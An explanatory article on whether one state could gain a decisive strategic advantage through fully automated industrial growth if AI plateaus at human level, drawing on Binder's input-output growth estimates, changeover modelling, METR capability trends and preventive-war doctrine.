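# Decisive strategic advantage from industrial and computing scale when AI intelligence plateaus

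## What a decisive advantage without superior intelligence would be

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human thinking. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it for the outcome in which one state, company or machine gets so far ahead that nobody can check it. They usually have a lead in intelligence in mind, but a state might also gain such an advantage through quantity alone. If AI came to do whatever work people can do and then stopped getting smarter, the first state to automate its industry could still build robots, chip plants, power stations and factories faster than its rivals. After some years, it might own so many more that its rivals could not resist it.

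### Domination by thought and domination by quantity

Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for world domination, and "other" could include industrial capacity. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every present and future attack. On that reading, a state that can destroy its rival but could be destroyed in return does not hold a decisive strategic advantage, however large its economy.

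In the usual account, the winner gains a decisive advantage by being more intelligent than everyone else. Bostrom compared humanity facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. A superintelligence might need few material resources at first, because it could find weapons, ways to break into systems, or strategies that nobody else had thought of.

A scale advantage is a lead in the quantity of robots, chips, energy and output, rather than in the quality of thought. In some ways it favours the leader (the state or bloc that automates its industry first) less than a lead in intelligence would. Power stations and factories are hard to hide, so the follower (the leader's main rival) can see them going up and understands what they are for. And if AI has stopped improving, the follower's AI can in time become as clever as the leader's, leaving the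 leader with only the advantage of what it built in the meantime.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes military dominance from a second way of turning size into a decisive advantage, in which a country grows until it produces nearly all of the world's output. The country would not attack anyone or break any international norm. Forethought presents the argument as tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader pulling ahead. This is a major omission because a country that expects to become irrelevant has strong reason to consider force.

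### Two versions of the plateau

An intelligence plateau is a state in which AI can do the work humans can do but gets no smarter, however much anyone spends on it. More chips can still run more AI workers, just as a larger payroll lets a company employ more people.

The boundary between this kind of advantage and superintelligence is not sharp. Bostrom includes a collective form of superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing organisation, so a hundred million tireless engineers of ordinary talent might eventually qualify. AI ability is also uneven, and a plateau would probably leave machines better than most people at mathematics and worse at judgement. "Human level" is therefore a simplification, but it is workable as long as no single system can do something that a capable human organisation could not understand or copy.

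A more consequential ambiguity is whether technology also stops improving. A plateau in intelligence does not by itself imply this, since human intelligence changed very little between the steam engine and the microchip. If AI stays at human level, the leader could still set great numbers of AI workers to research. Together they could keep improving machines, materials and weapons, even though each is no better than a human scientist. Frozen technology is a stricter assumption, under which production methods stop improving as well.

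Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made the stricter assumption in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He asked how fast a fully automated economy could grow with no superintelligence and no new technology, using data on American production methods from 2017. He made this assumption to keep his growth estimate low. He expected technology to advance, and argued that within a few doublings of output, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and their inventions would transform production again.

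Assuming that technology is frozen is cautious about the growth rate, but for dominance it helps the leader in some ways and hurts it in others. If two economies both double every year and one started two years earlier, that one is four times as large as the other and remains so, because equal rates of exponential growth preserve a ratio. Forethought's argument requires growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, so that the bigger side also grows faster and the ratio widens. Continued research is one possible source of such growth, but it also gives the follower something to copy, and copying is cheaper than inventing. Forethought regards this diffusion of technology as the most serious objection to its own case. With technology frozen, the leader has no new inventions to guard or to fight with. The later arguments about growth, catching up and weapons therefore come out differently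 depending on whether technology is frozen or research continues.

### Whether AI is levelling off

The plateau is a hypothesis, and measured AI capability was still rising in autumn 2026. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. On METR's original chart of this measure, the length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. The update shows that some abilities are still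 growing exponentially, but that models are weak in other areas. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR had also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can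 check only part of these findings.

Sceptics dispute how much such scores mean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts did. This is evidence that progress is slower than forecast but has not stopped. According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, a panel of twelve experts convened by Stanford University thinks developers are running short of good new data for ever larger models, which also cost too much to build. The panel expects the next gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

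Nobody can rule out a plateau. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, says it is plausible that by 2030 progress slows or stops, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically. It includes four scenarios from the OECD. In the one where progress stalls, AI plateaus well below human level. It can complete tasks that would take a person hours, but unreliably, and it needs people to prompt it and check its work. AI matches human remote workers by 2030 only in the fastest scenario.

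A plateau at roughly human ability would thus combine the AI capability of the fastest scenario with the lack of progress in the slowest. None of the four scenarios describes it, and no measurement points to it in particular. It is still worth considering because it shows how much of the danger would remain if superintelligence never came. If AI stalls below human level, people remain the bottleneck in industry and the argument from quantity barely applies. If AI surpasses human level, the leader gains superior intelligence as well as factories, so its advantage would not come from scale alone.

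### Preventive action

A leader's industrial advantage is decisive only if the leader uses it, and the use most often discussed is stopping the follower from building an equal industry. Preventive action is any step, from cutting off supplies to going to war, that a state takes to stop a rival from becoming a threat later. Politicians often confuse it with pre-emption. Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, a study for the US Army War College, distinguished the two by timing and motive. A state pre-empts when it strikes first against an attack that is under way or very credibly imminent. Its enemy has already decided on war, so the state can only choose whether to fight back before or after it is hit. A preventive war is "a war of discretion", in which the attacker could wait but fears how the balance of power would change if it did.

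Colin Gray, a strategist who thought preventive war was occasionally justified, held that the attacker must judge the future threat intolerable, expect other instruments to fail, expect to gain far more than it loses, and think military success highly probable. He also advised that preventive action should be a raid rather than an invasion and occupation, where there is a choice. A raid on a follower's chip plants would delay the follower. World domination would require much more, though the two aims are easy to confuse.

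Gray noted that judging a threat takes more guesswork the more distant it is. Industrial growth is hard to judge because a robot factory threatens nobody on the day it opens, and its output may go into houses or missiles. A leader may want to act before the follower automates, but the follower may also see the balance shifting against it each year and conclude that its own best chance is now.

### The chain of conditions

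For a scale advantage to become a decisive strategic advantage by way of arms, six things have to be true.

1. Human-level AI automates physical work as well as office work.
2. Automated industry then grows fast. Binder's estimate is that output could double roughly every year.
3. The leader's margin, which is the ratio of its usable capacity to the follower's, lasts. In the most favourable case for the leader it feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance, which RAND, an American research organisation, calls a decisive economic advantage.
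4. The output becomes arms, in time and of the right kinds.
5. Those arms permit action against the follower at a cost the leader would accept.
6. All of this happens before the follower catches up or strikes.

The claim holds only if all six conditions do, so it can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold about 26% of the time. The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these odds. The sixth condition also sets a deadline for the others, so a slow changeover to automated production can defeat the claim even if every other step works as its proponents expect.

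In his essay, Binder argues for the first two conditions and addresses the fourth briefly, saying that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and that a two-year head start means four times the production. He does not try to show that a fourfold margin would let a state subdue a rival without intolerable losses. Forethought's essay concentrates on the third condition and sets aside military considerations. Both essays give the least argument for the fifth condition, which mostly determines whether an advantage is decisive.

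Binder comes close to treating the first condition as a formality. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Doing every remote job, he argues, already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because mechanical engineers and animators need all of these, and a system with such skills can run a machine if given one. Industrial arms have surpassed the human arm in precision and force for more than half a century, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, but industry lacked a cheap controller that could see and think. Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour covers its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This assumes that the robot gets as much done in an hour as the worker.

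Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that AI capable of desk work could easily move on to physical work. Even in the fastest OECD scenario, where AI in 2030 is as good as human remote workers, robots still largely lag behind people at physical tasks unless developers have built them for the specific task, because skill at one physical task carries over poorly to others. Task-specific robots could still help expand industry, which, as Binder says, requires construction, machining and assembly but not robots that can replace doctors or babysitters. Much factory work is repetitive enough for such robots, but construction and repair are not. A lag in those areas would hinder expansion most, since every new factory must first be built.

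If an AI counts as human-level only once it can do physical work such as laying pipes and repairing conveyor belts, the first condition is true by definition. But the plateau then begins later, so a follower that was behind in computer-based work has had more years to catch up.

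## How fast a fully automated industry could reproduce itself

If the first condition holds and machines can do physical work as well as office work, industry could grow much faster than it does now, because the supply of workers would no longer limit it. Today, a manufacturer who doubles her machines must also double her workforce to double her output, and factories cannot produce workers. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. They have little reason to invest more, since there would be no workers to run the additional factories.

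In the extreme case where every machine needs one operator, an extra machine adds nothing once every operator has one. In real factories, extra equipment still helps, but each addition helps less than the one before. Robots that can do the operators' jobs remove this limit, because factories can build them. Industry can then expand as fast as it can copy all of its parts, including its workforce. The fastest yearly rate at which it can do this, if it reinvests everything, is its self-reproduction rate. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

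### From one machine to 398 industries

Take an imaginary economy that makes only one thing, a general-purpose machine that builds copies of itself. Each year a dollar's worth of machines turns out 80 cents' worth of new ones, after paying for the materials and power used. Over the same year 10 cents' worth wears out. If K is the stock of machines and the owners reinvest everything, then

dK/dt = (0.8 − 0.1) × K, so K(t) = K(0) × e^(0.7t).

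The self-reproduction rate is 0.7 a year. New machines start building others as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously, and after a year the stock is e^0.7, or about 2.01, times its original size. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, which is 0.693/0.7, or just under a year. (The rates below are all of this compounding kind, so 0.7 a year means a doubling and not a rise of 70%.)

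If the owners reinvest all of the net gain, the growth rate depends only on how much capital it takes to produce a dollar of goods a year and how quickly that capital wears out. Population size does not affect it. If they instead put half of the net gain into houses or missiles, the growth rate falls to 0.35 a year and the doubling time rises to two years. A state that arms early therefore grows more slowly, because missiles do not produce more capital.

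Real industries do not copy themselves directly. Machine builders need steel and steelworks need machines, so a supplier far up the chain can slow the whole economy. Suppose that each dollar's worth of new machines takes 50 cents' worth of steel, that a machine plant needs 50 cents of installed machinery for each dollar it produces in a year, and that a steelworks needs a dollar of machinery for each dollar of yearly steel. Producing a dollar of machines a year then requires 50 cents of machinery in the machine plant and 50 cents in the steelworks, or one dollar in total. Each dollar of machinery therefore yields a dollar of new machinery a year, and with wear of 0.1 the economy grows at 0.9. If the steelworks needed twice as much machinery, the total would rise to $1.50 and growth would fall to about 0.57, even with no change in the machine plant.

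Doing this for every industry takes an input-output table, the national account of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945, Binder says, he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, the accounts have to balance:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c.

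A holds the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the stock of buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The last term, c, is what people consume. To find the self-reproduction rate, one sets c to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate g, so that dx/dt = gx and

(I − A − D)x = gBx.

This is an eigenvalue problem. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to tables without negative entries, guarantees that there is a largest g and that only one mix of industries can sustain it.

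### What the American data give

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts, Binder solved this equation for the United States. He used the 398-sector 2017 tables, official figures for each industry's capital and how fast it wears out, and a Census Bureau survey of how fully plants use their equipment. He also added roads, water systems and public power companies, which private accounts leave out. This raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

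He then added the cost of the robots and computing that replace human workers. Every industry must have robots in proportion to the physical labour it used to employ, and buy computing in proportion to all the labour it used to employ. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time employees because it works around the clock. A server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and replaces about 130. The resulting annual self-reproduction rates depend heavily on how intensively the plants run.

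| How plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost | Central cost, with dearer extraction and construction lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

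At the central cost estimate, the doubling time is 1.2 years if plants run as they do now and about ten and a half months if they run round the clock. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the bottom two rows of the table, because robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but furnaces still have to cool. Running equipment harder may also wear it out sooner. He calculates that if wear rose in step with output, the round-the-clock growth rate would drop by about 2.5 percentage points and the theoretical maximum by about 9, which would make little difference.

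The cost of robots matters more than Binder's essay suggests. In its table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths, although the essay says the effect would not be significant. At current utilisation, the doubling time goes from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is still very fast by historical standards, but it would be a serious handicap in a race, because a rival with cheap robots would double its industry almost twice as often. The tenfold case is not remote, at least for the robot bodies. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Binder's figure of $30,000 assumes that manufacturers make them in the volumes of the car industry.

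His figure for computing is even less certain because it depends on an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of how much computation matches a human brain. The plausible range of that estimate spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold test covers only part of it. Binder concedes that AI needing a thousand times more computing could slow growth considerably, but he expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running a given level of AI keeps falling. If technology is frozen, that cost stops falling and the slowdown persists.

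The results seem to hold outside the United States. Binder repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 OECD countries and found comparable rates. With free labour, the coarser data gave 0.54 for the United States, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables, so he thinks the rate for a typical rich economy is close to 0.6. He found no reliable figures for China but expects its rate to be somewhat higher, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery for the same output. If so, starting from a less mechanised economy is no disadvantage once robots do the labour.

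These rates apply to an economy with a very different mix of industries from today's. In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. An existing economy must first spend years shifting towards this mix because, as Binder puts it in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it does not make enough of "the stuff that makes stuff".

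People would also consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model of how much a society would choose to save. After accounting for lags and higher extraction costs, he estimates growth of 0.32 a year for round-the-clock running (doubling in about 2.2 years) and 0.57 for the theoretical maximum (about 1.2 years). He doubts that competing states would save so little. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second within two years. Reinvesting more than its rival could therefore let a follower erase a modest head start or a leader extend one.

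### Waiting for factories

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. This delay matters little in an economy that grows by 2% a year, but in one that doubles every year, steel that sits in a half-built plant for two years could instead have gone into machines that quadrupled in number over that time.

The size of the effect follows from a short equation. Let r be the growth rate the economy would have if capital went to work at once, and let every new machine take a time L to enter service. The machines that start work today are those the economy committed L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Growth is therefore

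g = r × e^(−gL).

The unknown g is on both sides of the equation because a lag reduces growth more when growth is faster. Repeated substitution solves it. For r = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, putting 0.8 in place of g on the right-hand side gives 0.54. Putting in 0.54 gives 0.61, and further rounds settle at about 0.59. The lag therefore raises the doubling time from ten months to fourteen.

With a lag of two years, g falls to 0.38, and better machines that double r to 1.6 raise it only to 0.54. A state that builds in six months (r = 0.8, L = 0.5) therefore outgrows a rival that takes two years (r = 1.6, L = 2), even though the rival's machines are twice as productive.

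Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut this to three to six months. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually and the last materials sit unused only briefly. In the last column of the table, he assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If structures took two years and equipment six months, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, giving a doubling time of a year and a half.

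Later he gave each industry its own lag, counting only the time needed to make and install things, and got a similar answer. Buyers of turbines and transformers now wait years, but he left out the time spent queuing behind other buyers, which is most of the wait. That is reasonable for a maximum growth rate, since an economy that has expanded its turbine plants has no queue, but less reasonable for the first years of a race, when everyone wants turbines at once. He also left out all time spent on permits, which a government would have to choose to eliminate.

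### Better methods without new science

American producers chose the methods they used in 2017 because labour was expensive, capital was cheap and people had to be present. Binder argues that a robot economy would drop many of these methods and grow considerably faster, without inventing anything. He is most confident about the savings from removing people. Robots do not need offices, canteens, vehicle cabs or payroll departments. He gets a growth rate of 0.88 a year without these, assuming construction is as fast as the best existing examples.

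Three further changes are more speculative. First, AI could run every plant as well as the best are run now. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, though Binder assumes better management could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Second, manufacturers could build equipment that wears out sooner and costs less to make. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in thirty years, so a machine built to last that long would do nearly all of its work after its output had become negligible relative to the economy. Third, robots would replace a human worker at roughly 8% of the current wage, so producers could use more labour and fewer specialised machines. All the changes together give about 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

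As a check, Binder examined older American production methods. The self-reproduction rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because industry kept replacing workers with machines. This made each worker more productive but raised the capital needed for each ton of steel. If labour is nearly free, the older methods are cheaper. For each of 97 goods that he could compare across decades, Binder used a computer to find the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with the savings on people, management and durability, this gave a self-reproduction rate of 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

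Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The historical comparison is useful because it draws on factories that people actually ran. But it combines methods that no economy has used together, and some of the comparisons match goods by inflation-adjusted value instead of by weight. Economists used small changes in wages to measure how readily firms swap labour for machines, and Binder applies their results to a fall of more than 90%. He says the numbers from that step should not be taken too seriously. The range of 1 to 2 is best read as what a planner could aim for after the first few doublings. For an industry that only copies what exists, 0.6 to 0.9 a year is better supported.

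### Which forms of growth survive a plateau

Other researchers have reached similar figures. Binder cites a 2001 estimate by Robin Hanson, a 2023 estimate by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, and two from 2025, one by the research group Epoch AI and one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. All of these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement gives some support to the arithmetic but is not evidence that full automation will happen.

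Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* lists them as AI-directed human labour, autonomous replicators and atomically precise manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, that robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year, and that machines built atom by atom might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. A plateau in AI intelligence affects these stages very differently.

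AI-directed human labour needs only AI that can instruct and coordinate people as well as a good manager. AI that plateaus at human level could do this, but the tenfold gain looks doubtful if technology does not improve. Binder's figures imply that bringing average plants up to the standard of the best adds much less than 50%. The rest of the gain would have to come from office workers moving into physical jobs, longer hours and fuller use of plants, or new technology.

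A plateau in AI intelligence does not affect autonomous replicators (robots and factories that build more robots and factories), as long as the robots can do the work. Binder's figure of one doubling per year applies to this stage.

Atomically precise manufacturing would place individual atoms as specified, which nobody can do at industrial scale. It would remain unavailable if technology were frozen. If research continues at human level, it may still arrive, but nobody can say when, so a leader could not plan on it.

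In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder takes a middle ground and asks how fast energy production could multiply with known physics and some decades of engineering. He uses the payback time, which is how long an industry needs to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 1/10 per day.

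Payback times show which industries limit growth. With present technology, the payback time is about 18 days for the steel used in American steelmaking and about 29 days for the tools used in machine-tool manufacturing. It is about 10 days for computing, so robot brains are not the constraint in these figures. Fossil-fuelled power takes about 30 days, but if present-day solar panels supplied all the electricity, the payback time for power would be 1.6 years and growth could not exceed 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole always grows more slowly than its slowest industry would allow, because each industry must also supply the others. With solar power, Binder's overall growth rate is 0.48 a year.

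Binder then designs a solar power system for speed, with panels as thin as agricultural film that last one year instead of twenty-five. Including the factories that make it, such a system could double in ten days to a month. This is a limit for one sector, and Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips, with their longer supply chains, may be the tighter constraint. The design also requires solar cells that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale, so doubling in weeks belongs to the version of the plateau in which research continues.

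### Tasks that machines cannot do

A self-reproduction rate is the maximum rate at which an industry could grow. Vasco Grilo, a frequent contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, and commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Many economists think such an explosion is unlikely and forecast far slower growth.

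Forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. As Binder objects, the estimate essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade, a far lower plateau than the one considered here. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, define it as growth of 30% a year in world GDP, which would double output every 2.6 years. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that such growth would be unprecedented because it would mean massive increases in consumption. This may be right as a forecast of living standards, but a state building up its industry against a rival does not need consumers, because its factories can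 sell to other factories and to the army.

Forecasts stay low even when economists assume very capable AI. RAND modelled growth from 2025 to 2045, and in a scenario representing the possible emergence of AGI, it found that adopting AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of about 2% a year, that would double output in roughly twelve years. Binder criticises standard growth models in general for grouping bricklayers with barristers as "labour" and bulldozers with bridges as "capital", which makes them poorly suited to an economy where capital produces its own workers.

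A more serious objection concerns tasks that stay with people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, in which weak links limit total output. They applied this model to American growth since 1950 and found that machines had improved several percentage points a year faster than people. Yet better machines brought little growth unless they also took over new tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, Jones and Tonetti calculate, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The draft warns that its numbers will change, but the mechanism is familiar, since a faster computer does not speed up work that is waiting for a person's signature.

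Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. He expects that someone will have automated the last task by then.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, and economists worry about the same limit. If people do a share h of the work and machines do the rest in any quantity, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/h. That ceiling matters to an economist studying growth over a century. But if h is 5%, industry could still expand twentyfold, which would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year and could let one state overpower another. The objection therefore counts against dominance only if h is large. If people kept one task in five, output could grow fivefold, and industry would reach that limit in under three years. If they kept half the work, output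 could only double.

Two of Binder's assumptions are generous. The first is that every freed worker can take up the remaining work. If the last jobs are for electricians and commissioning engineers, many former accountants will not be able to do them, even with AI coaching. If only a quarter of the freed workers could switch, the human workforce in those jobs would grow about sixfold instead of twentyfold, and output would also grow only about sixfold. The second is that the remaining work is spread evenly across the economy. Construction, where robots are likely to lag, makes up about four times as large a share of output in a fast-growing economy as it does now. If the one task in 20 that still needs people were entirely in construction, the shift to a fast-growing economy would raise the number of human builders needed per unit of output about fourfold, limiting output growth to about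 fivefold.

Other considerations favour Binder. Robots need not replace doctors or babysitters for industry to grow. Those services may become very expensive, and economists are right to expect them to weigh on GDP, but only weak links inside the industrial supply chain would slow the production of machinery. Engineers can also often redesign a process to avoid tasks that are hard for robots, for example by prefabricating parts of a building in a factory.

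His expectation that somebody will automate the last tasks in time is less justified if AI intelligence plateaus. Automating them requires new technology, so it won't happen if technology is frozen. If research continues, an industry twenty times larger could assign a great many AI engineers to the problem, though each would be no cleverer than the people who had already failed to solve it.

If some work still needed humans, population would also matter again. Each side's output would be capped at its human workforce divided by the labour each unit of output still needs. A leader that started two years before an otherwise equal follower would be about three times as large while both grew at a rate of 0.59 a year. The leader would stop growing when it reached its cap, and the follower would catch up within two years. A follower with more workers would then keep growing and end up larger.

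## How long the changeover from today's economy would take

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy already reorganised for growth, and no such economy exists. Machinery would have to rise to about fifteen times its present share of American output. Even with unlimited money, machine-tool makers could not expand that much in a year, because they would first have to use their existing tools to equip more tool plants. Those plants would need buildings and metals, which the country also makes too little of. Most of its economy provides services and consumer goods, using facilities such as hospitals that cannot produce steel.

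The changeover is the time it takes to correct this imbalance. During this time, some industries grow much faster than others, and the economy as a whole grows more slowly than its self-reproduction rate.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

In the simplest version of the problem, investors put a fixed share s of national output Y each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If K is that sector's capital and g its self-reproduction rate, then

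dK/dt = gK + sY, so K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing a dollar of output a year takes k dollars of capital, this happens when K = kY, which is after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years.

With g at 0.6 and k at 3, for example, investing 13% of output doubles the economy in about four and a half years. The United States already spends about 13% of its output on buildings, equipment and housing. Binder's calculation gives about five years at that share, and about twelve years if investors put in only 0.1%.

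Investing 1/130 as much delays the doubling by only seven years, because the delay depends on the logarithm of s. Investing little at first would not prevent an industrial explosion, but it would be ruinous in a race. K is proportional to s, so if two equal economies start on the same day and one invests half as much, it has half as much automated industry as the other at every later date.

### Seventy-one industries and one planner

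Binder then drops the separate sector and models the whole American economy, divided into 71 industries. A planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capacity it gets. No industry can produce more than its installed capacity allows. Output must first cover the materials other industries use, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and consumption at today's level. Only the remainder can go into new capacity. Foreign trade stays as it is, so the planner cannot import extra machines.

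The planner's final goal hardly affects the plan. According to the turnpike theorem, a result from growth economics, a planner with a long enough horizon does best by moving the economy to its fastest-growing mix, keeping it there, and switching to the product it wants only near the end. A government that wanted as many missiles as possible in ten years would therefore spend most of the decade building machine tools and power stations, and would be short of missiles until the decade was nearly over.

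In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country starts with so little of both, while construction takes somewhat longer to double. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow most slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations require a lot of capital. Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything needs energy.

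| Years until utilities reach | 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, plants run as they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, plants run round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The cost of robots makes little difference to how long the first doubling takes at Binder's central estimate, but longer running hours shorten it by almost two years. Later doublings are faster, and by the third the economy has nearly reached the mix that grows fastest.

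These times assume that new plant starts operating as soon as someone pays for it and that people consume no more than they do today. Binder relaxes both assumptions for an economy running round the clock.

| Share of output saved | Construction lag | Years to 2 times today's utilities | Years to 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
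| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | Over 10 |

He considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Saving more than about 70% of output does not speed it up, because the capital-goods industries cannot absorb the extra investment. With a half-year lag, an economy that saves as much as it can takes 4.1 years to double, only about ten weeks less than one that saves half. Reinvesting more than a rival helps a lot once growth is under way, but in the first few years it helps much less than building faster.

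Demolishing existing assets does not help much either. The United States owns about $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would not need. Binder let the planner demolish such assets and reuse their parts, which saved at most a few months. The saving is small because people are using most of the assets and houses yield little factory equipment.

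Slow early growth also reduces the value of a head start. Suppose two equal economies each save half of their output and build with a half-year lag, but one starts two years before the other. After 6.6 years, the leader has four times today's electricity and the follower has a little over twice today's level, so the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.8. Binder's essay gives a factor of four for a two-year head start, but only because it assumes both economies already double every year.

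The planner has advance information about what every industry will need, information that no ministry or market has. Binder's essay describes a less orderly start, in which investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, prices of physical goods rise, idle factories reopen, and more people may work in factories for a while. The model also leaves out the time before investors act and assumes that builders already have mature methods of automated construction. Binder points out that the economy might already have shifted towards capital goods by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the changeover. But for an economy that uses existing methods and starts from today's mix, his times are closer to the fastest possible than to a forecast.

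### People working under AI direction

The model starts when machines can do all physical work, but AI might raise output earlier by directing people. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch the job and advise them as an expert beside them would. The AI could also compare recordings from whole factories to find better methods, and coordinate the many trades on a building site. None of this needs robots, so it could begin as soon as AI became good enough at desk work, if workers and regulators accepted it.

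Their estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output is the product of three factors, rounded down from twelve.

- Workers become about twice as productive. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Organisations become about three times as productive, because top firms are roughly three times as productive as average ones.
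- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave desk jobs that AI has taken over.

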